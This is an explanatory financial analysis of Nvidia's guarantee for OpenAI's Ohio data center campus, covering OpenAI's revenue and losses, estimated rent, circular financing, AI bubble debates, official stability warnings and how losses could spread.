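The Ohio guarantee has few of the features that protect Deere. It depends on one tenant, and nobody can move a data center campus to where demand is better. Nvidia's exposure does shrink, but over 20 years instead of five. 凤凰网 noted in August that Nvidia had not explained its internal controls for limiting its financial risks.

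The campus has one advantage over the networks that Lucent and Nortel financed. Its power supply would be useful to almost any AI company that was still expanding, whereas a failed phone company's network often duplicated one that its competitors already had.

### The memo of November 2025

Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent nine months before it signed the Ohio guarantee. The American Bazaar reported that in November 2025 Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo arguing that it did not resemble Enron, WorldCom or Lucent.

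The charge of circular financing came from a Substack essay by a little-known author, although the memo addressed Burry's posts first and is often described as a reply to him. Burry had mainly criticized Nvidia's share buybacks and the shares it gives employees, and he stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025).

Nvidia's claim that it does not resemble the famous accounting frauds has held up. Nobody has produced evidence that it invented sales, and it disclosed the $105 billion cap on the day it signed. Critics such as Ed Zitron found it odd that the company felt the need to deny the resemblance. *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, published in Where's Your Ed At, mocked it for spending thousands of words on the denial.

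The memo also denied that Nvidia engaged in vendor financing, according to *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. The denial was already debatable in 2025, when Nvidia had disclosed a lease guarantee capped at $860 million, and it is no longer true. The cap on the Ohio guarantee is 122 times as large. That guarantee covers buildings, not chips, but it is still a form of vendor financing because Nvidia gave it to win a customer's business.

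Nvidia also denies that it invests in customers to inflate its revenue, which is hard to test because it concerns motive. The sums involved have become much harder to dismiss, since Nvidia's spending on shares in other companies rose sharply in 2026.

The memo also answered claims that Nvidia's inventories were piling up and that its customers were struggling to pay. Tunguz found that over eight quarters before July 2026, customers took a steady 43 to 46 days to pay, which supports Nvidia's position on payments in 2025. In the July quarter, the amount customers owed grew 64 percent while revenue grew 18 percent. Nvidia attributed this to longer payment terms for some investment-grade customers, so the increase is not evidence that customers can't pay.

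## Whether OpenAI can pay the rent

OpenAI already takes in several times what the Ohio lease is likely to cost, but it has about $2.09 in costs for every dollar of revenue. To cover its costs by 2030, when the last of the guaranteed buildings should open, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by roughly 46 percent a year.

### Revenue and losses

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI is a private company, and these figures come from press reports of what it told investors on 10 November.

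| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Costs implied by those figures | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss excludes the shares OpenAI gives its employees, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Including that cost brings the loss to $13.5 billion, which is the operating loss the Financial Times reported, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026). The two figures in the press therefore don't conflict.

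OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, which is a recent month's sales scaled up to a year. Revenue for the whole quarter ran at only $40 billion a year. If the $50 billion reflects September's sales, that month's revenue was more than 40 percent above the average for July and August. New models might explain such a jump, but the $50 billion was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The $40 billion rate is therefore the safer starting point.

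Most of the recent growth came from businesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter and now makes up more than half of the total. If it doubled from the previous quarter, enterprise sales accounted for at least 75% of the $3.3 billion increase. Advertising in ChatGPT still brings in only about $1 billion a year.

### Cash and the delayed listing

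OpenAI last completed a funding round in March 2026, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In June it filed confidentially to list its shares, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. By September, chief executive Sam Altman had ruled out a listing that year, and OpenAI was talking to private investors instead, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

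Those talks have gone badly by OpenAI's standards. Investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion when OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, 2026). OpenAI then cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to up to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported the first $11 billion in early November.

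The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI was struggling to raise the rest of its $20 billion round and had given investors more time to commit (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a CNBC figure of $15 billion raised, which is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times' later figure of about $11 billion.

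The $11 billion is roughly one quarter's adjusted loss. Still, the new valuation is 47 percent higher than in March, and the whole AI sector was falling while OpenAI was asking for money. Landymore attributes that fall to worries about spending and possible regulation. Some investors also complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was spending cash too fast.

OpenAI hasn't published its cash balance. If the whole $122 billion had arrived and its adjusted losses equaled the cash it used, OpenAI would have had about $101 billion of that money left at the end of September. With the new $11 billion, it could fund losses at the third-quarter rate until about spring 2029. Both assumptions are generous, because investors often pay for large rounds in installments, and a company that buys chips spends the cash long before its operating loss reflects the full cost.

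### Estimating the rent

Neither OpenAI nor SB Energy has announced a yearly rent for the Ohio campus, but we can estimate it roughly from other figures that they and Nvidia have given. The table does this in three ways for the first 4.25 IT gigawatts. The first two assume that the landlord needs a 7 percent return over 20 years, which requires about $94 million a year in rent for every $1 billion invested.

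| Starting point | Calculation | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the site | $213–255 billion in total, minus $150–200 billion of chips, leaves $55–63 billion to recover | $5–6 billion |
| Cap on the signed guarantee | $105 billion to recover | $10 billion |
| SB Energy's backlog | $439 billion ÷ 20 years × 4.25 ÷ 8 | $12 billion |

The first estimate may be too low because Nvidia's cost per gigawatt might not include the new power plants, while the guarantee covers some power costs. The third estimate counts SB Energy's entire backlog as rent from the full 8-gigawatt campus. Some of that backlog belongs to other sites, which would lower the estimate. But if the Ohio part covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts, the rent could be as high as $22 billion.

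A rent of $5 billion to $12 billion would be 13 to 30 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI won't owe the full amount until about 2030.

The chips are harder to pay for than the buildings. If OpenAI replaced them every five years, they would cost $30 billion to $40 billion a year, several times the rent. OpenAI could in principle keep paying for the buildings and buy fewer chips, which makes the rent safer than the rest of its plans. But it would have little reason to keep renting buildings it couldn't afford to fill with chips.

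### The other bills

OpenAI has promised far more to other suppliers. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* that Oracle had $638 billion of contracted future revenue in mid-2026, and that the rating agency S&P estimated about half of it came from OpenAI. Subtracting that half, roughly $319 billion, from Ed Zitron's total of $748 billion for Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon leaves about $430 billion for Microsoft and Amazon.

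| Commitment | Size |
|---|---|
| Ohio rent, first 4.25 IT gigawatts | Perhaps $5–12 billion a year for 20 years |
| Ohio chips, first 4.25 IT gigawatts | $150–200 billion per generation |
| Oracle | About $319 billion |
| Microsoft and Amazon | About $430 billion |
| Custom chips from Broadcom | About $350 billion |
| AMD chips | 6 gigawatts |

OpenAI also rents computing from CoreWeave and others. Adding all of this up would count some chips twice, because Oracle and Microsoft buy Nvidia chips to serve OpenAI. Capacity is a better measure. OpenAI's plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom total about 28 gigawatts. At $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, Nvidia's 12 gigawatts alone would cost $600 billion to $720 billion, and all 28 would cost $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

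According to Hong, Nvidia acknowledges in its investor materials that OpenAI will have to reinvest future revenue to pay for this. OpenAI doesn't have the money now, and neither company claims that it does.

### Customers, investors and suppliers

OpenAI has said it will pay the Ohio rent from revenue and investors' money. Its suppliers are a third possible source. Nvidia provided $30 billion of the March funding round, about a quarter of the total, and AMD has promised its own shares to OpenAI, which could sell them.

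If Nvidia's money pays for a site that only Nvidia's chips can fill, the deal is plainly circular. Similarly, SoftBank took part in the November funding round and owns SB Energy, so OpenAI could use some of SoftBank's money to pay rent to SoftBank's own subsidiary.

杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*, lists the investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price among the buyers of OpenAI shares in November. Neither sells chips or data centers, so their investment isn't circular. But critics doubt that anyone outside the AI industry will pay enough for what these data centers produce, and outside investment doesn't resolve that doubt, because the investors are themselves betting that customers will pay later. If customers don't, the investors will stop buying shares and OpenAI will stop paying rent.

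Investors' willingness to pay also depends partly on suppliers, because OpenAI is worth more with the huge campus that Nvidia's guarantee helped it get. Lenders are already wary of OpenAI's valuation. 董 reports in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* that they cut a loan to SoftBank, secured on its OpenAI shares, from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found OpenAI, a private company, hard to value.

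Unlike investors, customers pay for something they want and don't expect the money back. Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell told Rooprai and Bautzer that some circular financing was inevitable in an industry with so few large companies, and that the biggest test was whether the investments earn decent returns. Those returns would come from customer revenue. Even that revenue is imperfect evidence, because some of OpenAI's business customers are probably start-ups spending their own investors' money.

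A fair test of whether OpenAI can pay the rent is whether customers cover all of its costs, including the rent. OpenAI's revenue already exceeds any likely rent, but money is interchangeable, so this doesn't show that customers pay the rent and investors pay for everything else. OpenAI also can't earn that revenue without the chips, staff and research that investors are currently helping to pay for.

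### How fast revenue must grow

The estimate below starts from OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rate of $40 billion a year and asks how much it would need four years later, in the third quarter of 2030. It makes these assumptions:

- A gigawatt of computing costs about $10 billion a year. Chips that last five years make up about $8 billion of that, and rent about $2 billion.
- Computing is two thirds of OpenAI's costs when it reaches the larger capacities in the table. Staff and everything else make up the rest.
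- "Today's costs" means the third quarter's adjusted costs multiplied by four, or $84 billion.
- The Ohio rent is $8.5 billion a year, the middle of the $5–12 billion range, and the Ohio chips cost $35 billion a year.

| What customers would have to cover in 2030 | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's costs and the Ohio rent | $92 billion | 23% |
| Today's costs, the Ohio rent and the Ohio chips | $127 billion | 34% |
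| 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing and other costs | $180 billion | 46% |
| All 28 planned gigawatts and other costs | $420 billion | 80% |

The third row is probably the most useful, because Nvidia says OpenAI has committed to or planned 12 gigawatts through 2030. At that capacity, computing would cost about $120 billion a year. OpenAI's $748 billion of contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon give a similar figure, $125 billion a year, if the payments are spread evenly over six years.

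OpenAI has recently grown much faster than any row requires. Its revenue nearly tripled in a year, and even its 18 percent growth in the second quarter, which looked slow at the time, would compound to 94 percent a year. But companies seldom keep growing this fast as they get bigger. In the third row, OpenAI would have to add more than $50 billion of yearly revenue between 2029 and 2030, more than its entire revenue today.

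Reaching $180 billion by 2030 also wouldn't make OpenAI self-supporting in the meantime. If costs rose steadily from $84 billion to $180 billion while revenue grew 46 percent a year, the losses would total about $150 billion, more than OpenAI raised in March and November combined. The gap would be larger if OpenAI bought its chips outright and paid upfront.

In this scenario, customers would cover about four fifths of OpenAI's costs in 2029, when much of the Ohio site is due to open. OpenAI would therefore still need money from investors or suppliers in the early years of the lease, even if everything went well.

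### Is demand strong enough?

OpenAI's revenue grew 49 percent in the third quarter, about twice as fast as its costs, which grew 24 percent. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even in about a year, with revenue of around $50 billion a quarter. If costs kept growing by 24 percent but revenue growth fell back to 18 percent, it would never break even. One good quarter isn't enough to tell which scenario is more realistic.

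The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the jump to demand for newer models and enterprise products. That demand is the optimists' best evidence, since businesses can cancel software that isn't worth the money.

NVIDIA argues that a shortage of computing power limits AI labs more than a lack of customers does. "In the AI economy, compute is revenue," Jensen Huang wrote in his August essay. If he is right, the Ohio campus would largely pay for itself, because OpenAI could sell whatever the new chips produce.

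OpenAI's pricing is harder to fit with this view. A company that can't meet demand would normally raise prices or leave them alone, but OpenAI cut them aggressively in 2026 to win business customers. After a 30 percent price cut, customers have to buy 43 percent more before revenue recovers, and OpenAI has to run more computing to serve them. The cuts may be sustainable if newer models and chips cost much less to run. OpenAI may also be accepting lower margins in order to grow.

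Competition is the more likely reason for the cuts. Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter, and in the third it reported revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The revenue gap is smaller than it looks because the two companies treat partner sales differently. When a cloud company resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic includes the sale in its revenue, whereas OpenAI leaves out the partner's cut of some such sales. That accounting difference is too small to explain the gap in losses. OpenAI lost nearly 24 times as much as Anthropic, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

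Anthropic's results suggest that an AI lab can come close to covering its costs with customers' money, at least for a while. They also suggest that the customers OpenAI is counting on may prefer another lab. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, so OpenAI can't assume that demand will keep growing as fast for every lab.

Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, threaten both OpenAI and Nvidia. A customer that gets good enough results from one can leave OpenAI, or threaten to leave to get a lower price. Open-weight models still need computing power, so they threaten Nvidia and the value of the Ohio buildings less than they threaten OpenAI's ability to pay the rent.

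### The search for a credit rating

OpenAI has moved toward a credit rating but doesn't appear to have one from a major agency. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026), bankers for both firms were lobbying S&P and Moody's in September 2026 for quick ratings of BBB-, the lowest investment grade, so that the companies could borrow in the corporate bond market. An investment-grade rating might also end Nvidia's guarantee.

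Oracle's rating shows how hard BBB- would be for OpenAI to reach. Oracle made more than $20 billion of operating profit in its last fiscal year, over 30 percent of its revenue. But S&P cut it to BBB- in July, partly because of its heavy spending and partly because it depends so much on OpenAI, which the agency called a key credit risk. S&P would have to explain why OpenAI, which has large losses, deserved the same rating as a profitable supplier it had downgraded partly for relying on OpenAI.

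OpenAI's main argument that it can pay the rent would be its valuation. A company worth $1.25 trillion can pay its debts by selling shares, as long as investors want them. The trouble with the November funding round weakens that argument considerably.

Early signs point to a lower rating. In October, AIR Platforms, a small start-up that uses AI to rate borrowers, rated OpenAI below investment grade and Anthropic within it, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). But fund managers expect Anthropic to get only BB, two steps below BBB-, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). If Anthropic gets BB with much smaller losses than OpenAI, OpenAI is unlikely to do better soon.

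Even an investment-grade rating might not make borrowing cheap. SpaceX sold bonds in the summer of 2026, and investors soon demanded a higher return on them than its rating implied.

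## Whether the deal is evidence of an AI investment bubble

The Ohio guarantee is good evidence that AI financing could spread losses from one company to others. It is much weaker evidence that AI shares are overpriced or that companies are building too many data centers. People who call AI a bubble often mean all three.

A bubble is a period when prices or spending rise beyond what later income can justify. An investor who pays $100 for a share needs future profits worth $100 today, and a company that spends $50 billion on a data center needs to earn it back before the equipment wears out. The claim that AI investment is a bubble can therefore be tested, but only slowly, as the income comes in or falls short. A fall in share prices doesn't prove that there was a bubble, because shares fall for other reasons too.

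Roytburg put AI investment at close to $600 billion for 2026. If two thirds of that buys chips that last five years and the rest buys buildings that last 20, the owners have to recover about $90 billion a year from that one year's spending, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. After five years of such spending, they would need $450 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. Google, Meta and Microsoft also earn money by using AI in their own products, though that income is hard to separate from the rest. Either the labs' revenue has to grow several times over, or the big companies have to earn enough from their own use of AI to cover most of the buildout.

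### Are AI shares overpriced?

The guarantee shows that some of the sales investors expect from Nvidia depend on Nvidia's own credit. European Central Bank (ECB) staff wrote more generally that a chipmaker's financing inflates its expected revenue because reported demand is "partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

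This weakens the usual test of whether shares are expensive, which compares the price with forecast profit and can't detect whether that forecast relies on sales that may stop. In late July the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, traded at 21.8 times forecast profit, below its ten-year average of 23.6, 鲍 reported, so it looked cheap by this measure. But suppose a share costs $220 and analysts forecast a profit of $10 per share, a ratio of 22. If $2 of that profit comes from supplier-financed sales that later stop, the ratio is really 27.5.

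US shares as a whole looked more expensive. Rising profit forecasts had lowered the same ratio over the past year, but it was still above its historical median, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability.

The best evidence against overpricing is that AI companies have already earned much of the forecast income. Nvidia's sales rose 106 percent in the quarter to 26 July, which Estrada called the "toughest rebuttal yet" to bubble skeptics. Nvidia then forecast sales of at most $110.1 billion for the next quarter and made $115.8 billion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also said that profits at the core AI companies had eased the pressure on valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026).

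Still, Nvidia's sales would also rise fast in a bubble, as the telecom equipment makers' sales did, until its customers found that they couldn't earn back what they had spent. The revenue of the companies that use the chips is a better guide to whether there is a bubble. Estrada reported that nearly 20 companies in Nvidia's start-up ecosystem had annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 in the fourth quarter of the previous year.

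Nvidia's Colette Kress also told analysts that venture investors had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that start-ups spend roughly 70 percent of such funding on computing. She cited this as a sign of strong demand, but it also means that investors, not customers, are paying for about $280 billion of computing.

Lenders can be cautious about OpenAI even if its shares are fairly priced. Suppose a company has a one in four chance of failing and a three in four chance of being worth $1.6 trillion. Shareholders could sensibly value it at $1.2 trillion, while a lender would face a 25 percent chance of default without sharing in the success. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, wrote in January that share prices had run far ahead of debt prices, which they saw as a sign of tension. Part of that gap could reflect the difference between owning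 a risky company and lending to it.

### The share falls of autumn 2026

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of US-listed shares, fell 5.5 percent, which left it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main US index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week of 16 November before partly recovering, and described Nvidia as leading the swings. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) reported another drop on 4 December, which took the Nasdaq Composite slightly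 below its 5 November level.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the 5 November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed the volatility to uncertainty about how fast companies will build data centers and how much they will earn from them. Neither singles out supplier financing. The Ohio guarantee may have added to the general worry about financing, but its terms hadn't changed since August, so it probably didn't trigger the fall.

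The November falls had other possible causes. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that Nvidia reported results on 17 November without Jensen Huang. Government bond yields were also near two-decade highs in several countries, which lowers the present value of distant profits. If the annual return investors want rises from 7 to 8 percent, the present value of a $100 profit due in ten years falls by about 9 percent, from about $51 to about $46, even if forecasts for AI stay the same.

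The Bank of England also found that hedge funds had amplified some market moves by cutting their borrowing. It still considered valuations stretched by some measures after the falls, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

### Are companies building too many data centers?

SB Energy needed a guarantor because lenders wouldn't take OpenAI's risk at the price it wanted. Their judgment about one tenant over 20 years is weak evidence that the buildings will stand empty, because SB Energy could find another tenant if it lost OpenAI. Three other large companies had shown interest in the site, and rents for older Nvidia chips had been rising, so there was no sign of a glut in 2026, though it is too early to know about 2030.

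The guarantee could help cause a glut, though. A developer who has to borrow at 7 percent won't build a data center expected to earn 6 percent a year, but one who can borrow at 5 percent on Nvidia's credit will. If the lenders were right about the risk, Nvidia has helped to get a data center built that wasn't worth building. But Nvidia sees orders from most of the industry, so it plausibly knows more about demand than the lenders do, in which case it has corrected their mistake.

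Other companies' interest in the site is also weaker evidence of lasting demand than it looks, because they may be competing with one another. In its June annual report, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, modeled AI investment as a contest. In the model, competition drives up spending until the industry's total payoff after costs shrinks and possibly turns negative (Fortune, 2026).

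Suppose four companies are competing for a market worth $100 billion. If each spends $20 billion, together they make a profit of $20 billion. If the fear of falling behind pushes each to spend $30 billion, together they lose $20 billion. The BIS warned that disappointing returns could lead to a "protracted investment bust".

Hong called the Ohio campus a test of whether AI can earn enough revenue from outside the industry to justify what AI companies are financing. It is a fair test, but the first building won't open until 2028.

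### Borrowed money and official warnings

Companies paid for most of the early AI boom from their own profits, and now they borrow much more. By October 2026, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 第一财经. Estimates of AI's share of the bond market vary because they count different borrowers and different bonds:

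| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Share in 2026 | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Borrowing for advanced computing, as a share of investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies | About 31% | Under 6% in 2023 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related financing, as a share of US investment-grade issuance | Nearly 25% | – |
| IMF | All bonds from the largest data center operators, as a share of investment-grade issuance worldwide | 10% | Under 1% in 2024 |
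| Bank of England | AI-related bonds from the largest data center operators, as a share of investment-grade corporate issuance | About 8% | – |

Borrowing doesn't make spending wasteful, and companies as rich as Microsoft can repay a lot of debt. But when a debt-funded project fails, lenders share the losses, and some of them may have borrowed money too.

Many financial commitments also don't appear as debt. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Nvidia, and the Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. The two totals can't be added together because they probably cover many of the same contracts. The cap on the signed guarantee is less than 3 percent of the ECB's total. That total is for the second quarter, so it should not include the guarantee.

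Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is an example of this kind of financing without a supplier's backing. A joint venture owns the $27 billion project, and the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80 percent of it, which keeps the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. Lichtenberg reported that the bonds yielded 6.58 percent despite a strong A+ rating. If investors are as wary of the Ohio project, Nvidia's backing may get SB Energy a good rating but not the lowest borrowing costs.

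Official concern about circular financing grew during the year. In April, the IMF wrote that the effect of such financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". In October, the IMF named a fall in the value of AI-related assets as one of three main risks to markets. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the IMF's review of 14 circular deals since 2023, in which investors provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

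The IMF found that circular AI deals carry the same wrong-way risk that Nvidia faces in Ohio. A few of the companies receiving the money account for most of the financing and most of the promised revenue, according to Stan (2026), *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

Other institutions followed in November. The Federal Reserve observed that makers of AI chips often guarantee the chips' future value, and that these chipmakers and the large cloud companies could lose far more in a downturn than their recorded debts suggest. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said circular financing made "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". This is probably the most useful point in these reports for judging the Ohio deal, because an outsider can see that OpenAI wants the campus but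 not how much of it OpenAI would rent on its own credit.

*美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents to the Federal Reserve's autumn survey named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in May. The 87 percent figure overstates the fear of a bubble because the answers included cyberattacks that use AI. A warning in a financial stability report is also not a forecast, since these reports exist to describe what could go wrong.

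### How losses could spread from Ohio

If OpenAI defaulted after the Ohio buildings opened, the losses could spread like this:

1. SB Energy loses its rent but still owes its lenders.
2. Nvidia pays the shortfall on each finished building, though the lenders may have to wait a year or more for some of the money.
3. Nvidia saves cash by cutting share buybacks, investments in other companies and support for smaller cloud companies. Some of those companies then struggle to pay their own lenders.
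4. Oracle and OpenAI's other suppliers lose a large customer. The Ohio guarantee doesn't protect them or their lenders, or anyone who lent OpenAI money for chips.
5. Investors become wary of all AI debt. Funds that need cash sell other assets, and companies that have nothing to do with AI find it harder to borrow.

Researchers at the BIS had already listed the activation of guarantees as one way that trouble in AI financing could spread. But a guarantee can also stop losses from spreading. Suppose SB Energy pays for a $12 billion building with $10 billion of loans and $2 billion of its own money. OpenAI then defaults, the building sells for $3 billion, and Nvidia has guaranteed a value of $9 billion. Nvidia would pay the $6 billion difference. Because the lenders are paid before SB Energy, they would lose $1 billion instead of the $7 billion they would lose without the guarantee.

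| Who loses | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Lenders | $7 billion | $1 billion |
| Nvidia | $0 | $6 billion |
| Total | $9 billion | $9 billion |

The guarantee doesn't reduce the total loss but moves most of it from the lenders to Nvidia's shareholders. That is probably safer for the financial system as long as Nvidia is sound. Nvidia can lose $6 billion without missing a payment, whereas a fund that has borrowed to buy SB Energy's debt might have to sell other assets.

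The danger is that many of the losses would then fall on Nvidia, which needs the same cash for its other commitments. The BIS raised a related worry about "the same asset being pledged multiple times", according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Several groups of creditors are counting on Nvidia's cash, although the company hasn't legally pledged it to anyone.

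Savers could lose much more through Nvidia's shares than through SB Energy's debt. If an AI slump cut Nvidia's late-July market value by a third, shareholders would lose about $1.6 trillion, roughly 20 times the $80 billion Nvidia might owe in a severe default. Pension funds and ordinary savers own many of those shares through index funds. Most of that loss would happen even without the guarantee.

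Economists disagree about how well insurers and pension funds would cope with losses on the debt. Slok (2026), an economist at Apollo, argues that they are safer lenders than banks because depositors can withdraw money overnight, while a pension fund may not have to pay out its money for 20 years. Apollo has an interest in this view because it is a partner in Nvidia's financing plan, but the argument is sound, if incomplete, since a lender that doesn't need its money soon can wait for a new tenant.

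Vamvakidis and Wu point out that these institutions hold more assets that are hard to sell, and more derivatives, which can require cash at short notice. The institutions also increasingly rely on the same asset managers, which makes them more likely to all sell at once. Long-term funding makes a sudden run less likely, but it doesn't reduce the loss if a building is worth much less than the loan.

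A fall in AI assets would also affect banks. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure includes exposure to large technology firms and utilities, so it is not an estimate of losses. In the euro area, the ECB thinks banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could lose money through their links with funds and insurers. Euro-area investors are also buying bonds that AI companies issue in euros, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

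### The SEC staff letter on data center bonds

A data center's owner can raise money through securitization, by selling bonds that pay investors from the site's income. After the 2008 crisis, US rules required firms that issue asset-backed securities to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. On 23 July 2026 the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the SEC's staff to confirm that certain data center bonds fall outside those rules. The staff agreed six days later, according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*. Latham sent its request three days before the Journal reported on the Ohio deal, so it was not responding to that deal.

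The staff's reasoning depends on what backs the bonds. A pool of car loans turns into cash as borrowers repay, but a data center earns money only if someone runs it. According to the law firm Dechert, the letter covers deals in which the bond issuer owns the data center and pays investors from its operating income. Besides the 5 percent requirement, these deals are exempt from some disclosure duties, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026), and from a rule that stops the firms involved from betting against their own investors.

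The change may be smaller than it sounds. Sponsors of these deals typically hold 30 percent anyway, or $300 million on a $1 billion data center, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Secures SEC Relief for Data Center Securitizations*. That is six times the old minimum. Investors presumably insist on this, but they are more likely to stop during a boom.

The letter has no legal force, and banks' capital rules define securitization separately, according to an article on Mondaq. Alston & Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026) says that bonds backed by a mortgage on a single property with a single borrower still need separate analysis.

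That last limit could matter in Ohio, where SB Energy might borrow against one campus with one tenant. The letter would probably apply if SB Energy sold bonds directly through the company that owns the buildings, but it might not if a bank made a mortgage loan and repackaged it. SB Energy hadn't announced either kind of deal by early December. A lawyer at Katten said it wasn't clear whether Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan would use securitization, though the letter would seem to apply if it did.

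The guarantee could also weaken the checks on a project like the Ohio data center, because a lender that relies on Nvidia has less reason to scrutinize OpenAI. Nvidia would still have a strong reason to be careful, but because it also makes money by selling the chips, it has more reason than an ordinary lender to back a doubtful project.
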